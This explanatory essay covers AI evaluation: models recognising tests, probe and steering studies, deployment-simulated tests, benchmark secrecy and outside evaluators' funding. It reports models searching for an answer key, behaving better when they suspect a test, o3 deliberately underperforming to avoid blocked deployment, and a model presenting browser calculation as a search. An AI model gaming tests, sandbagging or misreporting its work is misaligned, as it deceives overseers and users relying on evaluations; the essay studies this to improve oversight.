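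Harder tasks would solve part of METR's problem by extending the range in which it can measure strong models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update. According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. When humans judge the work, a model has no automatic scorer to trick, but it can still try to please the judges.

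## Evaluation awareness: whether systems behave differently when tested

On two BrowseComp questions, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that it was being tested and searched for the answer key. Evaluators also worry that a model might recognise a safety test, behave well because of it, and behave worse with real users, which would be harder to detect. The test result would then be a poor guide to how the deployed product behaves, even if the questions, scorer and harness were all sound.

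### Four claims and their evidence

Saying that a model "knows it's being tested" can mean several things. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. Researchers who examine models' inner workings further claim that the model internally represents the difference between tests and real use.

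| Claim | Evidence needed | What this evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can tell tests from real use | Its answers when asked about a mixture of both | Whether it would notice without being asked |
| It represents the difference internally | A pattern in its internal activity that separates new examples of both | Whether the pattern affects anything it does |
| It says so | Its written reasoning during the test | What it recognised but didn't write down |
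| It acts differently because of it | A change in behaviour when researchers raise or lower the suspicion and keep the task the same | Whether they changed anything besides the suspicion |

Recognizing a test distorts the result only if the model behaves differently because of it. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 5 percent of conversations it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80 percent of test runs and 5 percent of real conversations, it will give harmful help in 1 percent of test runs but 4.75 percent of real conversations. If another model were just as good at spotting tests but behaved the same either way, its test result would be accurate.

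### How well models recognise tests

Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first large measurement of evaluation awareness in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Half came from tests and half from real use, and each half contained equal numbers of chats and agent tasks. Nine models judged whether each transcript came from a test, using five wordings of the question, and two people did the same for comparison.

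The study measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Each transcript gets a score for how likely it is to be a test. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. If two tests score 90 and 60, and two real conversations score 70 and 20, the test scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

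Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model overall, scoring 0.83. In chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77 and the people scored 0.81. Agent tasks were easier to classify. Gemini scored 0.95 on them and the people scored 0.996, although two reviewers are too few for a strong human baseline. Models mentioned clues such as formatting and artificial web pages, and some named the benchmark. They could sometimes tell from the question itself, reasoning that only an evaluator would ask it.

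All the models classified conversations as tests too often. The AUROC doesn't reveal this bias because it depends only on the order of the scores, which would stay the same if every score rose by ten points. The bias matters in real use, where tests are rare. If the scores for tests and real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.83 allows a cut-off that correctly flags 75 percent of tests and wrongly flags 25 percent of real conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, more than 99 percent of the flagged conversations will be real. A model that became more careful whenever it suspected a test would then also be more careful in a quarter of its real conversations, which would narrow the gap between its behaviour in tests and in real use.

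### Signals inside open-weight models

Anyone with a model's weights can record its internal activity as it processes text. To build a linear probe, researchers average this activity separately for prompts that resemble tests and prompts that resemble real use, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction. They score new text by how far the activity it produces lies along that direction.

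*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied such probes to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The signal grew smoothly with model size, and the paper presents this trend as a way to forecast awareness in larger models. But the Qwen family's results did not fit the trend, and the paper left them out of its main analysis, saying the Qwen models might be contaminated.

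Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen. He compared the probe with the models' own answers on 400 questions, half of them from test contexts:

| Model and size (billions of parameters) | AUROC of internal signal | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
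| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

As model size increased, the signal rose and fell in Qwen and declined in Gemma. These results conflict less with the 2025 study than they appear to. Qwen 2.5 is the only family the two studies share, since the 2025 study's Gemma and Llama models came from different generations, and that study found no steady rise in Qwen 2.5 either. The main disagreement is over whether Qwen should have been excluded. Manek ran two checks for memorised questions and found no sign of them, which weakens the case for exclusion. Both studies also report each model's best result from any layer,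 which slightly favours large models because they usually have more layers.

In most of the models Manek studied, the internal signal seems stronger than the models' answers. The comparison is rough because AUROC and accuracy are different measures, and the smallest Llama model gave usable answers to only 60 percent of the questions.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared probes of models' internal activations with what the models wrote unprompted. In all six models, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.7, yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. The probe's scores did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation between scores and mentions never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the models a random direction did at least as well. The probe had to separate ordinary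 chats from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, so it may have detected the style of MASK questions rather than testing in general.

A probe that separates two large groups of prompts may fail on a single conversation. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried ten probes and two other kinds of method, but none could predict the symbol from the model's internal activity reliably better than chance. However, the symbol appeared on 99.7 percent of MMLU exam questions and only 5 percent of the harmful requests in a safety benchmark, so it may be a better label for exam-like text than for safety tests.

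### What a falling rate of mentions means

Companies' system cards usually report how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues relay figures from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had measured:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
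| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The first row suggests that the newer model had become better at recognising tests and less likely to say so. A reader who saw only the second row would conclude instead that it was less aware of them.

The evaluation company Apollo Research found a similar drop in how often OpenAI's models mentioned being tested. According to Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it was in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. Without a measure of recognition, nobody can tell whether Sol suspected tests less often or wrote about them less. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives a rate of 48 percent, but that rate isn't comparable because it counts any reasoning about how the task would be graded. The Information reports that Anthropic's Mythos mentioned tests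 more often than Opus 4.6.

These rates depend heavily on the test. The Opus 4.6 card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, says Apollo found no egregious misalignment in early versions of the model, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment. The UK institute's rate for Opus 4.6 was 2.3 percent. Differences between the model versions may explain part of the gap, but differences between the tests probably explain more. Models usually mention being tested only rarely outside alignment tests. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5 percent in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

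### Experiments that change the suspicion

The simplest way to study evaluation awareness is to compare a model's behaviour in runs where it mentions a test with its behaviour in runs where it doesn't. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) makes this comparison for Qwen3-32B, using 55 harmful requests, each repeated 500 times. The model refused in 34.7 percent of runs where it didn't mention a test, 42.6 percent of runs where it wrote that the user might be testing its abilities, and 79.8 percent of runs where it wrote that the user might be testing its limits. Combining the two kinds of mention into a single figure for "awareness" would hide this difference.

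Some requests may produce both more suspicion and more refusals. When each request counts equally, the difference between no mention and a safety mention falls from 45 points to 35. Zhuang and Aranguri also chose requests that made the model suspicious unusually often, so the figures don't describe harmful requests in general.

To test for cause and effect, Donnelly and colleagues took runs that didn't mention a test, replaced one sentence of the model's reasoning with a sentence about being tested, and let the model continue. Compliance differed by 21.9 points depending on whether the inserted sentence was about following complex instructions or about the ability to refuse. But the paper contradicts itself about which kind of sentence makes the model more compliant, so the experiment supports only the claim that the wording matters. A sentence about refusing may also introduce refusal into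 the model's reasoning, regardless of any awareness of being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who added and removed mentions of tests in other open-weight models and found small effects at most.

Researchers can also tell the model that it is being evaluated. In *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values bias their answers, such a note greatly reduced the bias in almost all models. This is good evidence that announcing a test can change behaviour, but weaker evidence about unannounced tests, since a model may treat the note as a request to be careful. The researchers took the result as evidence that the models had not secretly suspected a test beforehand, because if they had, the note would have changed little.

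Anthropic used another method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, called steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it works. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, steering reduced the rate at which Sonnet mentioned being tested from about 80 percent to between 0 and 40 percent, depending on the version of the method. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0 percent to between 1 and 9 percent. If steering changed only the model's suspicion that it was being tested, the ordinary test failed to detect a misbehaviour rate of up to 9 percent. The rate could be higher still, because some versions left much of the suspicion in place.

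But steering can easily change more than the model's awareness of being tested. Zhuang and Aranguri note that the directions researchers use to suppress awareness overlap with those for a user's intentions, and that steering in unrelated directions has sometimes worked too. Heidari and colleagues found that some settings made Qwen3-32B return empty answers. A convincing experiment therefore needs a comparison in which researchers steer just as strongly in an unrelated direction, and a check that the model can still do ordinary tasks.

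Research from OpenAI counts against assuming that a model will always behave well when it suspects a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) follows the training of the company's o3 model. Mentions of alignment tests rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during training meant to improve the model's abilities. In one of those tests, the model could give a safety board false copies of its private survey answers. It reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change. Training also changed much else, so this doesn't isolate the effect of awareness.

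### Tests built from real conversations

Evaluators can try to keep systems from recognising a test by making it resemble real use. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI published evaluations in December 2025 that were built from users' conversations, and reported far less awareness than in its usual tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger version of this work at OpenAI. The researchers removed identifying details from real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next answer. Automated graders measured how often several kinds of misbehaviour occurred, and the researchers compared these rates with what happened after release.

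They also measured awareness in GPT-5.2:

| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Reasoned about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Traditional alignment tests | 98.9–100% | 1.2–26.8% | 61.9–76.0% |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the model labelled 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests. The other two rates were also close to those for real use. Some of the real conversations labelled as tests came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork, so a few of the labels counted as mistakes were arguably correct.

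Similar rates don't prove that the model can't tell simulated conversations from real ones, since it might do better when shown one of each side by side. The researchers ran a side-by-side test on coding tasks, where a simulation must also imitate tool results. At first, GPT-5.4 picked out the real version 88.4 percent of the time. After they gave the simulator access to the original session, the code and past tool results, this fell to 50.5 percent, about chance. For ordinary chats, the awareness figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. A new model might notice that the earlier answers are not in its own style.

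The method was also reasonably good at predicting misbehaviour. Among kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, it predicted the direction correctly in 92 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered in its announcement. According to the paper, they include a change to the method made after GPT-5.4's release, but before the researchers had looked at the data used to check them.

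OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it can't replace tests for rare and severe harm. The method also depends on private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which still allows a useful rough estimate.

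Testing agents on real conversations solves only part of the problem, because the surrounding computer system can also look artificial. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a way to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment, using records of the institute's staff working with Claude Code. If a strange task makes a model suspicious, it will also be suspicious when a real user sets the same task, so the test remains representative. If the suspicion comes from the test environment, the result may not carry over to real use. The furniture shop's old tickets are real, but a test copy of its order system with only 200 customers could still look like a test.

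### Pattern matching or purpose

Sceptics argue that much of this research shows only that models recognise artificial text. A spam filter also separates two kinds of message without having any plans.

Several findings support them. GPT-5.2 based its classifications largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Heidari and colleagues found the internal difference even in models trained only to continue text, before any training as assistants. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain why they classified a prompt as a test. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, more than 90 percent of the reasons cited formatting or artificial details. In models with around 12 billion, the share was about 60 percent, and most of the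 other reasons involved remembering a benchmark or working out the purpose of the question. These stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused the classifications, because models often describe themselves inaccurately.

Singh and Chaudhary also rewrote the prompts and steered the models, and report that this changed the models' "behaviour" in 70.5 percent of cases on average. "Behaviour" here means the label, which changed from "evaluation" to "deployment". The experiment doesn't show whether the models would have treated users differently.

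The sceptical reading is probably right about most of the detection results, especially in small models. But the tests could still be unreliable, because a model can behave differently when tested without intending to. If training rewards refusals mostly on text that looks like a test, the model may learn to refuse that kind of text more often, and its score will overstate how safely it behaves in real use. The remedy depends on why the model behaves differently. More natural wording should help if the model reacts to format, but a model that reasons about the consequences of a test could look for other clues.

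An OpenAI experiment on o3 helps to separate the two. The researchers told the model that it was being evaluated. In one version, scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the other, scoring below the threshold would. During training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the version where a high score would block deployment. In that version, the finished o3 also underperformed in 10.8 percent of samples, up from 1.7 percent at an earlier stage of training. The two versions looked almost the same, so format alone can't explain the difference. This is one artificial scenario, and OpenAI saw reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.03 percent of the ChatGPT answers it sampled. But the experiment is better evidence of purpose than correctly sorted transcripts are.

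## Announcing the tests or keeping them secret

Models can sometimes recognise an unannounced test, but their developers are often told about tests directly. An evaluator may tell them what a test covers, how it is scored or even what the questions are. Some of this information helps developers build a better product, but some only helps them raise its score.

### What an evaluator can disclose, and to whom

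Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, divide a benchmark into design and content. The design is the quality the benchmark is supposed to measure, together with the evidence that it does so. The content is the questions, the answer key and the rules for turning answers into a score. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, want benchmark makers to publish the design and keep the content private. But a developer can do very different things with a scoring rule and with a list of questions, so a finer division is useful:

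| What the evaluator discloses | Honest use | Misleading use |
|---|---|---|
| The qualities tested | Work on skills that customers need | Neglect everything else |
| The scoring rule | Set the product up correctly, or object to a bad rule | Satisfy the scorer without doing the task |
| Sample questions | Check formats and tools | Train on many close imitations |
| The exact questions | Find errors and contest them | Memorise the answers |

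For example, a developer who had seen the tests for SWE-bench's pylint task could have objected to the unstated function name before anyone published a score.

Customers need to know which qualities were tested and how they were scored, because a score means little without that information. They seldom need the exact questions. Some of the experiments on evaluation awareness found that telling a system it is being tested can change its behaviour.

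An evaluator may also disclose questions unintentionally, since a developer can store every question sent to its model through its API. Truong and colleagues contrast this with human exams, where candidates remember little of what they saw. A hidden test therefore stays secret only if the developer chooses not to keep the questions or the evaluator can run the model on its own computers.

### Lazear's model

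The economist Edward Lazear studied the same choice in schools. His article *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) grew out of a working paper, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004), which compares exams with traffic police. If a city has few police officers and keeps their locations secret, drivers may decide the risk of being caught is small and speed everywhere. If it announces the locations, drivers will at least slow down there. On the Fourth of July weekend in 2004, the California Highway Patrol announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of one motorway.

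In a simplified version of the model, there are N skills and the exam tests m of them. A student loses K for each tested skill they lack, and learning a skill costs c. If the questions are secret, any given skill has a chance of m/N of being on the exam, so learning it is worthwhile when:

c < (m/N)K

All skills are equally hard to learn, so the student learns either all N or none. If the examiner announces the questions, the student ignores the untested skills and learns the m tested ones as long as c is less than K.

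Suppose there are 1,000 skills, the exam tests 50 and K is 100. With a secret exam, the expected loss from not knowing a skill is 5. Lazear also considers a middle course, in which the examiner announces a pool of skills that might be on the exam but keeps the choice within the pool secret. With a pool of 500, each skill in it has a one in ten chance of appearing, so the expected loss from not knowing it is 10.

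| Cost of learning a skill | Skills learned: secret exam | Skills learned: announced pool of 500 | Skills learned: exact 50 announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 8 | 0 | 500 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Secrecy works best when learning takes little effort, and full disclosure works best when it takes a lot. In between, announcing a pool of skills from which the questions will be drawn can work better than either. At an effort level of 8, the examiner could announce a pool of up to 624 skills and the student would still learn them all. Asking more questions can also get the student to learn more. With 81 questions instead of 50, the student would learn all 1,000 skills at the same effort level, even if the exam were secret.

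The results are less extreme if some items are harder to learn than others. In Lazear's numerical example, there are 100 items, the test has ten questions, K is 0.5, and the difficulty of learning an item ranges from 0 to 1. If most items are hard to learn, students learn an average of 2.5 items when the questions are announced and 0.25 when they are kept secret. If most are easy, students learn more under secrecy, with an average of 9.75 items against 7.5.

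There is some evidence that people do prepare this narrowly. *Teacher Incentives* (2010) describes a programme in Kenya that rewarded teachers for their students' exam results. Scores rose on the exams linked to the rewards but not on unrelated exams. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions, but they didn't come to school more often or set more homework. Lazear also cites research on students who switched from one standard test to another. They did worse at first and then improved, but when they retook the old test, they scored lower than they had before.

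### Where AI developers differ from students

Lazear's case for disclosure assumes that the announced items are worth knowing, which is true of ten spelling words for Friday's test. But a developer that has the exact questions can train a model to repeat 50 answers, which costs much less than teaching it 50 skills and doesn't help customers. The last column of the table would then contain zeros. The argument works better if the evaluator announces a skill, such as handling disputed charges, and keeps the questions secret.

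The model also treats the effort needed to learn each skill as independent of the others, although Lazear acknowledges that a student who has mastered algebra will find calculus easier. Training a language model can improve many skills at once, so a developer that prepares for 50 announced skills may improve others without trying. But the training may also improve very little else, as happened when Singh and colleagues trained a language model on Chatbot Arena data.

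A fixed penalty is unrealistic too. A developer that publishes its own scores can leave out a bad one, which makes K close to zero. K can be very large for a widely followed benchmark, but Lazear points out that higher stakes also give people more reason to find out what is on the test. A developer that receives every question through its API can find out easily.

The biggest difference is the test's purpose. Lazear's model is about incentives to learn, and he says that using tests to gather information would require a different model. A buyer mostly wants information. Announcing the questions can improve the product but make the score much more misleading. Suppose a developer faces a cost of 8 per skill. If the questions are announced, it teaches its product 50 skills and scores 100 percent, although the product has only 5 percent of the skills. If the test is secret, it teaches the product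 nothing and gets an accurate score of zero.

Announcing a test therefore makes most sense when the evaluator cares about the tested skills themselves and doesn't want to generalise from them. The furniture shop could tell its vendor that it will check whether refunds go to the right account. The shop wants the product to have that skill, however the vendor achieves it, and can use new tickets for every test.

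### Public, hidden, split and fresh questions

Truong and colleagues compare benchmarks mainly by the incentives they create and the trust they deserve. Each design has a statistical cost as well:

| Design | Example | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions | HELM, a set of tests from Stanford | Anyone can find faults or repeat the test | Scores may reflect memorised answers |
| Hidden questions | NIST's tests of face recognition | Developers can't practise on them | Outsiders can't check the questions |
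| Public practice set, hidden final set | Competitions on the website Kaggle | Developers get feedback, and a gap between the two scores is a warning sign | Fewer questions count towards the final score |
| Fresh questions | LiveBench, which changes its tasks monthly | Old answers soon lose their value | A change in score may come from the questions |

Researchers can find out how much memorisation affects scores by writing a private test that closely matches a public one. *NitiBench+* (2026) cites one for school arithmetic, GSM1k, on which several families of models did up to 13 percent worse than on the public original. Truong and colleagues cite a smaller example, in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten old programming problems from the website Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. If the two sets were equally hard, a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, even with only ten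 problems in each.

How far hidden questions can be trusted depends on the organisation that holds them. NIST keeps its face images secret even after a test, but it sells no face-recognition software and publishes detailed reports on errors and demographic bias. Scale AI runs a leaderboard called SEAL with hidden questions. Truong and colleagues warn that these questions may resemble the training data Scale AI's clients have bought, and nobody outside the company can compare the two.

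*NitiBench+*, a benchmark on Thai law, publishes 498 questions for practice, keeps 500 for the test and holds 672 in reserve in case the test leaks. It suggests that a model whose practice score is far above its test score has seen the practice questions. The gap has to be fairly large, because a model that gets 80 percent right can easily score five points higher on one set of this size than on another by chance. A single test using all 1,670 questions would have a margin of error of only about two points.

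*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical safety, tested this kind of warning sign by cheating on purpose. The researchers had published 30 percent of the cases and kept the rest private. They gave one system the public cases and their recommended answers with every question, and trained another on such cases. Both systems were nearly perfect on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. Splitting the cases can therefore catch crude memorisation, but it may not catch a developer that trains on thousands of imitation cases, because this could raise both scores.

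Gaps in ordinary models are harder to interpret. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Nearly every model did better on the public half. The gap averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models. If the public tasks were easier, all the models would show a gap, so the general pattern proves little. The differences between companies are more suspicious, but the public tasks may simply suit some companies' models better. *MCP-Atlas* treats the gaps as a reason to look further and doesn't claim that any model had memorised answers.

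Publishing questions doesn't always spoil them. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several mental skills, ability estimates from the public and private questions correlated at 0.97 across 47 model configurations, and no model did suspiciously well on the public questions. This may be because developers had not trained on them yet, in which case the result could change as the benchmark gets older.

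Fresh questions offer stronger protection, and a program can easily produce them by changing the names and numbers in a template. But then the same model may get different scores on different days. If this month's questions are three points harder than last month's, a model that has improved by three points will get the same score as before. Evaluators can correct for this by testing some older models again on the new questions.

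### Should the scoring rule be secret?

Several economic models support some secrecy about scoring. Truong and colleagues describe work by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) in which an evaluator announces two possible ways to weight the results but doesn't say which will apply. The shop's manager could tell her vendor that either accuracy or speed will count for more, which would give the vendor reason to work on both. This approach works better than announcing the exact weights when those being evaluated dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the evaluator does.

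Secrecy can also make decisions less accurate. Truong and colleagues cite research by Ghalme and colleagues (2021) on the "price of opacity", which found that this can happen when the evaluator doesn't know what people believe the hidden rule to be. Secrecy can be unfair as well, because developers who compare their scores can work out more about a fixed hidden test than a developer that has only its own results.

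Truong and colleagues nevertheless count the scoring rule as content and would keep it private. They argue that Chatbot Arena's public formula encourages developers to aim for a high rating there instead of general quality. But a secret formula would hardly have stopped Meta from testing 27 variants and releasing the best one, since Meta would still have received each variant's score. Developers also need to know what counts as success so that they can work toward it or dispute it. It is usually enough to hide the questions and answers, and perhaps the exact weights, while publishing the criteria.

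### Releasing every result or supervising a secret exam

Two recent proposals seem to conflict. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for evaluators to publish each question, the test conditions, the model's answer and its score. Its authors have built an archive, OpenEval, with more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose testing models on secret questions in supervised exams.

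A total score can hide why models get questions right. One test in the archive, part of a benchmark called bAbI, is meant to measure simple deduction. In a typical question, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model has to name what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the questions by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the answers. One group contained all the questions with the answer "sheep", and another contained nearly all those with the answer "wolf". The models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name, not only on their ability to reason.

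The same data can expose faulty questions. Strong models should get a question right more often than weak ones. On one question from MMLU, the correlation between getting it right and doing well on the rest of the test was 0.84. On others it was around zero or negative, which may mean that the questions are ambiguous or the official answers are wrong. If every model fails a question, this method can't tell whether it is faulty or just very hard. But the models' published answers might show that several good models gave the same "wrong" answer, which would be a good reason to check the answer key.

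One objection to publishing test questions is that developers can train on them. According to the proposal, developers can use the published lists to remove test questions from their training data, and outsiders can use the published data to investigate suspected contamination. Removing the questions helps only with developers that want to be honest. The proposal also supports hidden test sets, access for verified researchers and publication after a fixed delay, which answer the objection better.

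Wohnig and colleagues face the opposite objection, that nobody can tell whether a secret test is fair. In their example of a biased selection, two models each solve half of all tasks, but the test contains only tasks that the first solves and the second fails. The first model scores 100 percent and the second scores zero, although the two are equally good. Wohnig and colleagues say Humanity's Last Exam has a milder version of this problem because its makers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any new model.

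Before a test in their prototype, PeerBench, each question writer publishes a "hash", a short code calculated from the questions. Anyone who later receives the questions can recalculate the code and see whether the writer has changed them. After the models have answered, a random draw determines which questions the writer must reveal, so that other participants can repeat part of the test. At the end of the round, which lasts about a month, the writers publish everything and never use those questions again. Only models released before the writing began can take part. Wohnig and colleagues would also keep old questions open for practice.

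A hash proves that nobody changed the questions, but not that the questions were good, so the pylint fault would have passed this check. Other participants might find the fault among the revealed questions, and everyone could look for it at the end of the round, but a preliminary score might already have been in the news by then. Even so, a delay of a month is much better than the year and a half that many of FrontierMath's errors remained.

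PeerBench's principles require every model to run in a sealed environment, but in the procedure Wohnig and colleagues describe, question writers send their questions to the developers' own servers. A developer could recognise the test and answer with a more powerful system than the one it sells. The researchers also leave open how to combine scores from many writers fairly.

The two proposals are similar in that one accepts a delay before publication and the other publishes everything after a delay. They differ over what people should be able to see during the delay, when buyers may already be relying on the score. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents for discrimination, lets a third party audit its private questions without seeing them. Such an audit can check some properties of a test, but someone has to read a question to notice that it is unfair.

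The delay should be longer when the questions are harder to replace. *NitiBench+* has enough questions in reserve to replace its test once, and problems that take a mathematician days can't be replaced every month. The furniture shop can replace its questions more easily because new tickets arrive every day. Its manager can tell the vendor what she will test and how she will score it, provide a batch of old tickets for practice and keep the 200 test tickets secret. After the decision, she can show the vendor the 21 tickets its assistant failed so that the vendor can dispute them.

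If the vendor shows that the shop's records were wrong on four of those tickets, the score rises from 89.5 to 91.5 percent. But the vendor has no reason to report tickets wrongly scored as successes, so the manager should have her staff recheck some of the 179 successes. She can then give all 200 tickets to the vendor for practice and draw new ones for the next review.

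## Outside evaluators: who pays them, what they may see and what follows

Secret questions and supervised exams need somebody outside the company to run them. For the most advanced models, that is often one of a few small organisations. These organisations depend on developers for anything the public can't see, such as unreleased models and training records, so a developer can influence them even without paying them.

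### Four evaluators and their money

METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon chart, also reviews the risk reports that developers write about themselves and tests the systems they use to monitor their own agents. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against the people who are supposed to control them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds tools for examining models' behaviour and investigates incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, describes its mission in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are.

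METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff, takes no payment for its risk assessments, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. CNBC reports that by August 2026 METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. This money can't buy access to unreleased models, and in a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledges that needing such access gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. It also shares a research centre with some of their employees, and some people on the project that the disclosure covered had close personal relationships with company staff. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of computer systems, told NPR that some overlap is hard to avoid because people with the right expertise will probably have crossed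 paths.

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for their current work there, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI, including the study of o3's reasoning about tests. That gives Apollo useful knowledge of the company's methods, but it also means Apollo will be assessing a research partner. British taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute, so it doesn't need income from developers. But no British law requires developers to submit their models, and some of the institute's results reach the public in a developer's own documents, as its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 did.

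*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68 percent were the developers' own. The same few outside evaluators appeared in the cards of several developers, and in some cases a developer had funded an evaluator that tested its models. The study could trace only the relationships that evaluators and funders disclose, so it may have missed others.

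### From pledges to contracts

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because those problems arose much earlier in development. A company's staff may use a model for months before the public does, and the risk depends partly on how the company monitors it. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

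On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Anthropic soon announced its first partner, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work directly, and Accenture already has an arrangement with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest. Anthropic did acknowledge that nobody had yet settled how to fund such work, and said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

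On 29 September, President Trump presented a one-page accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. One clause encourages companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and a company can satisfy that clause with an evaluator it chooses itself.

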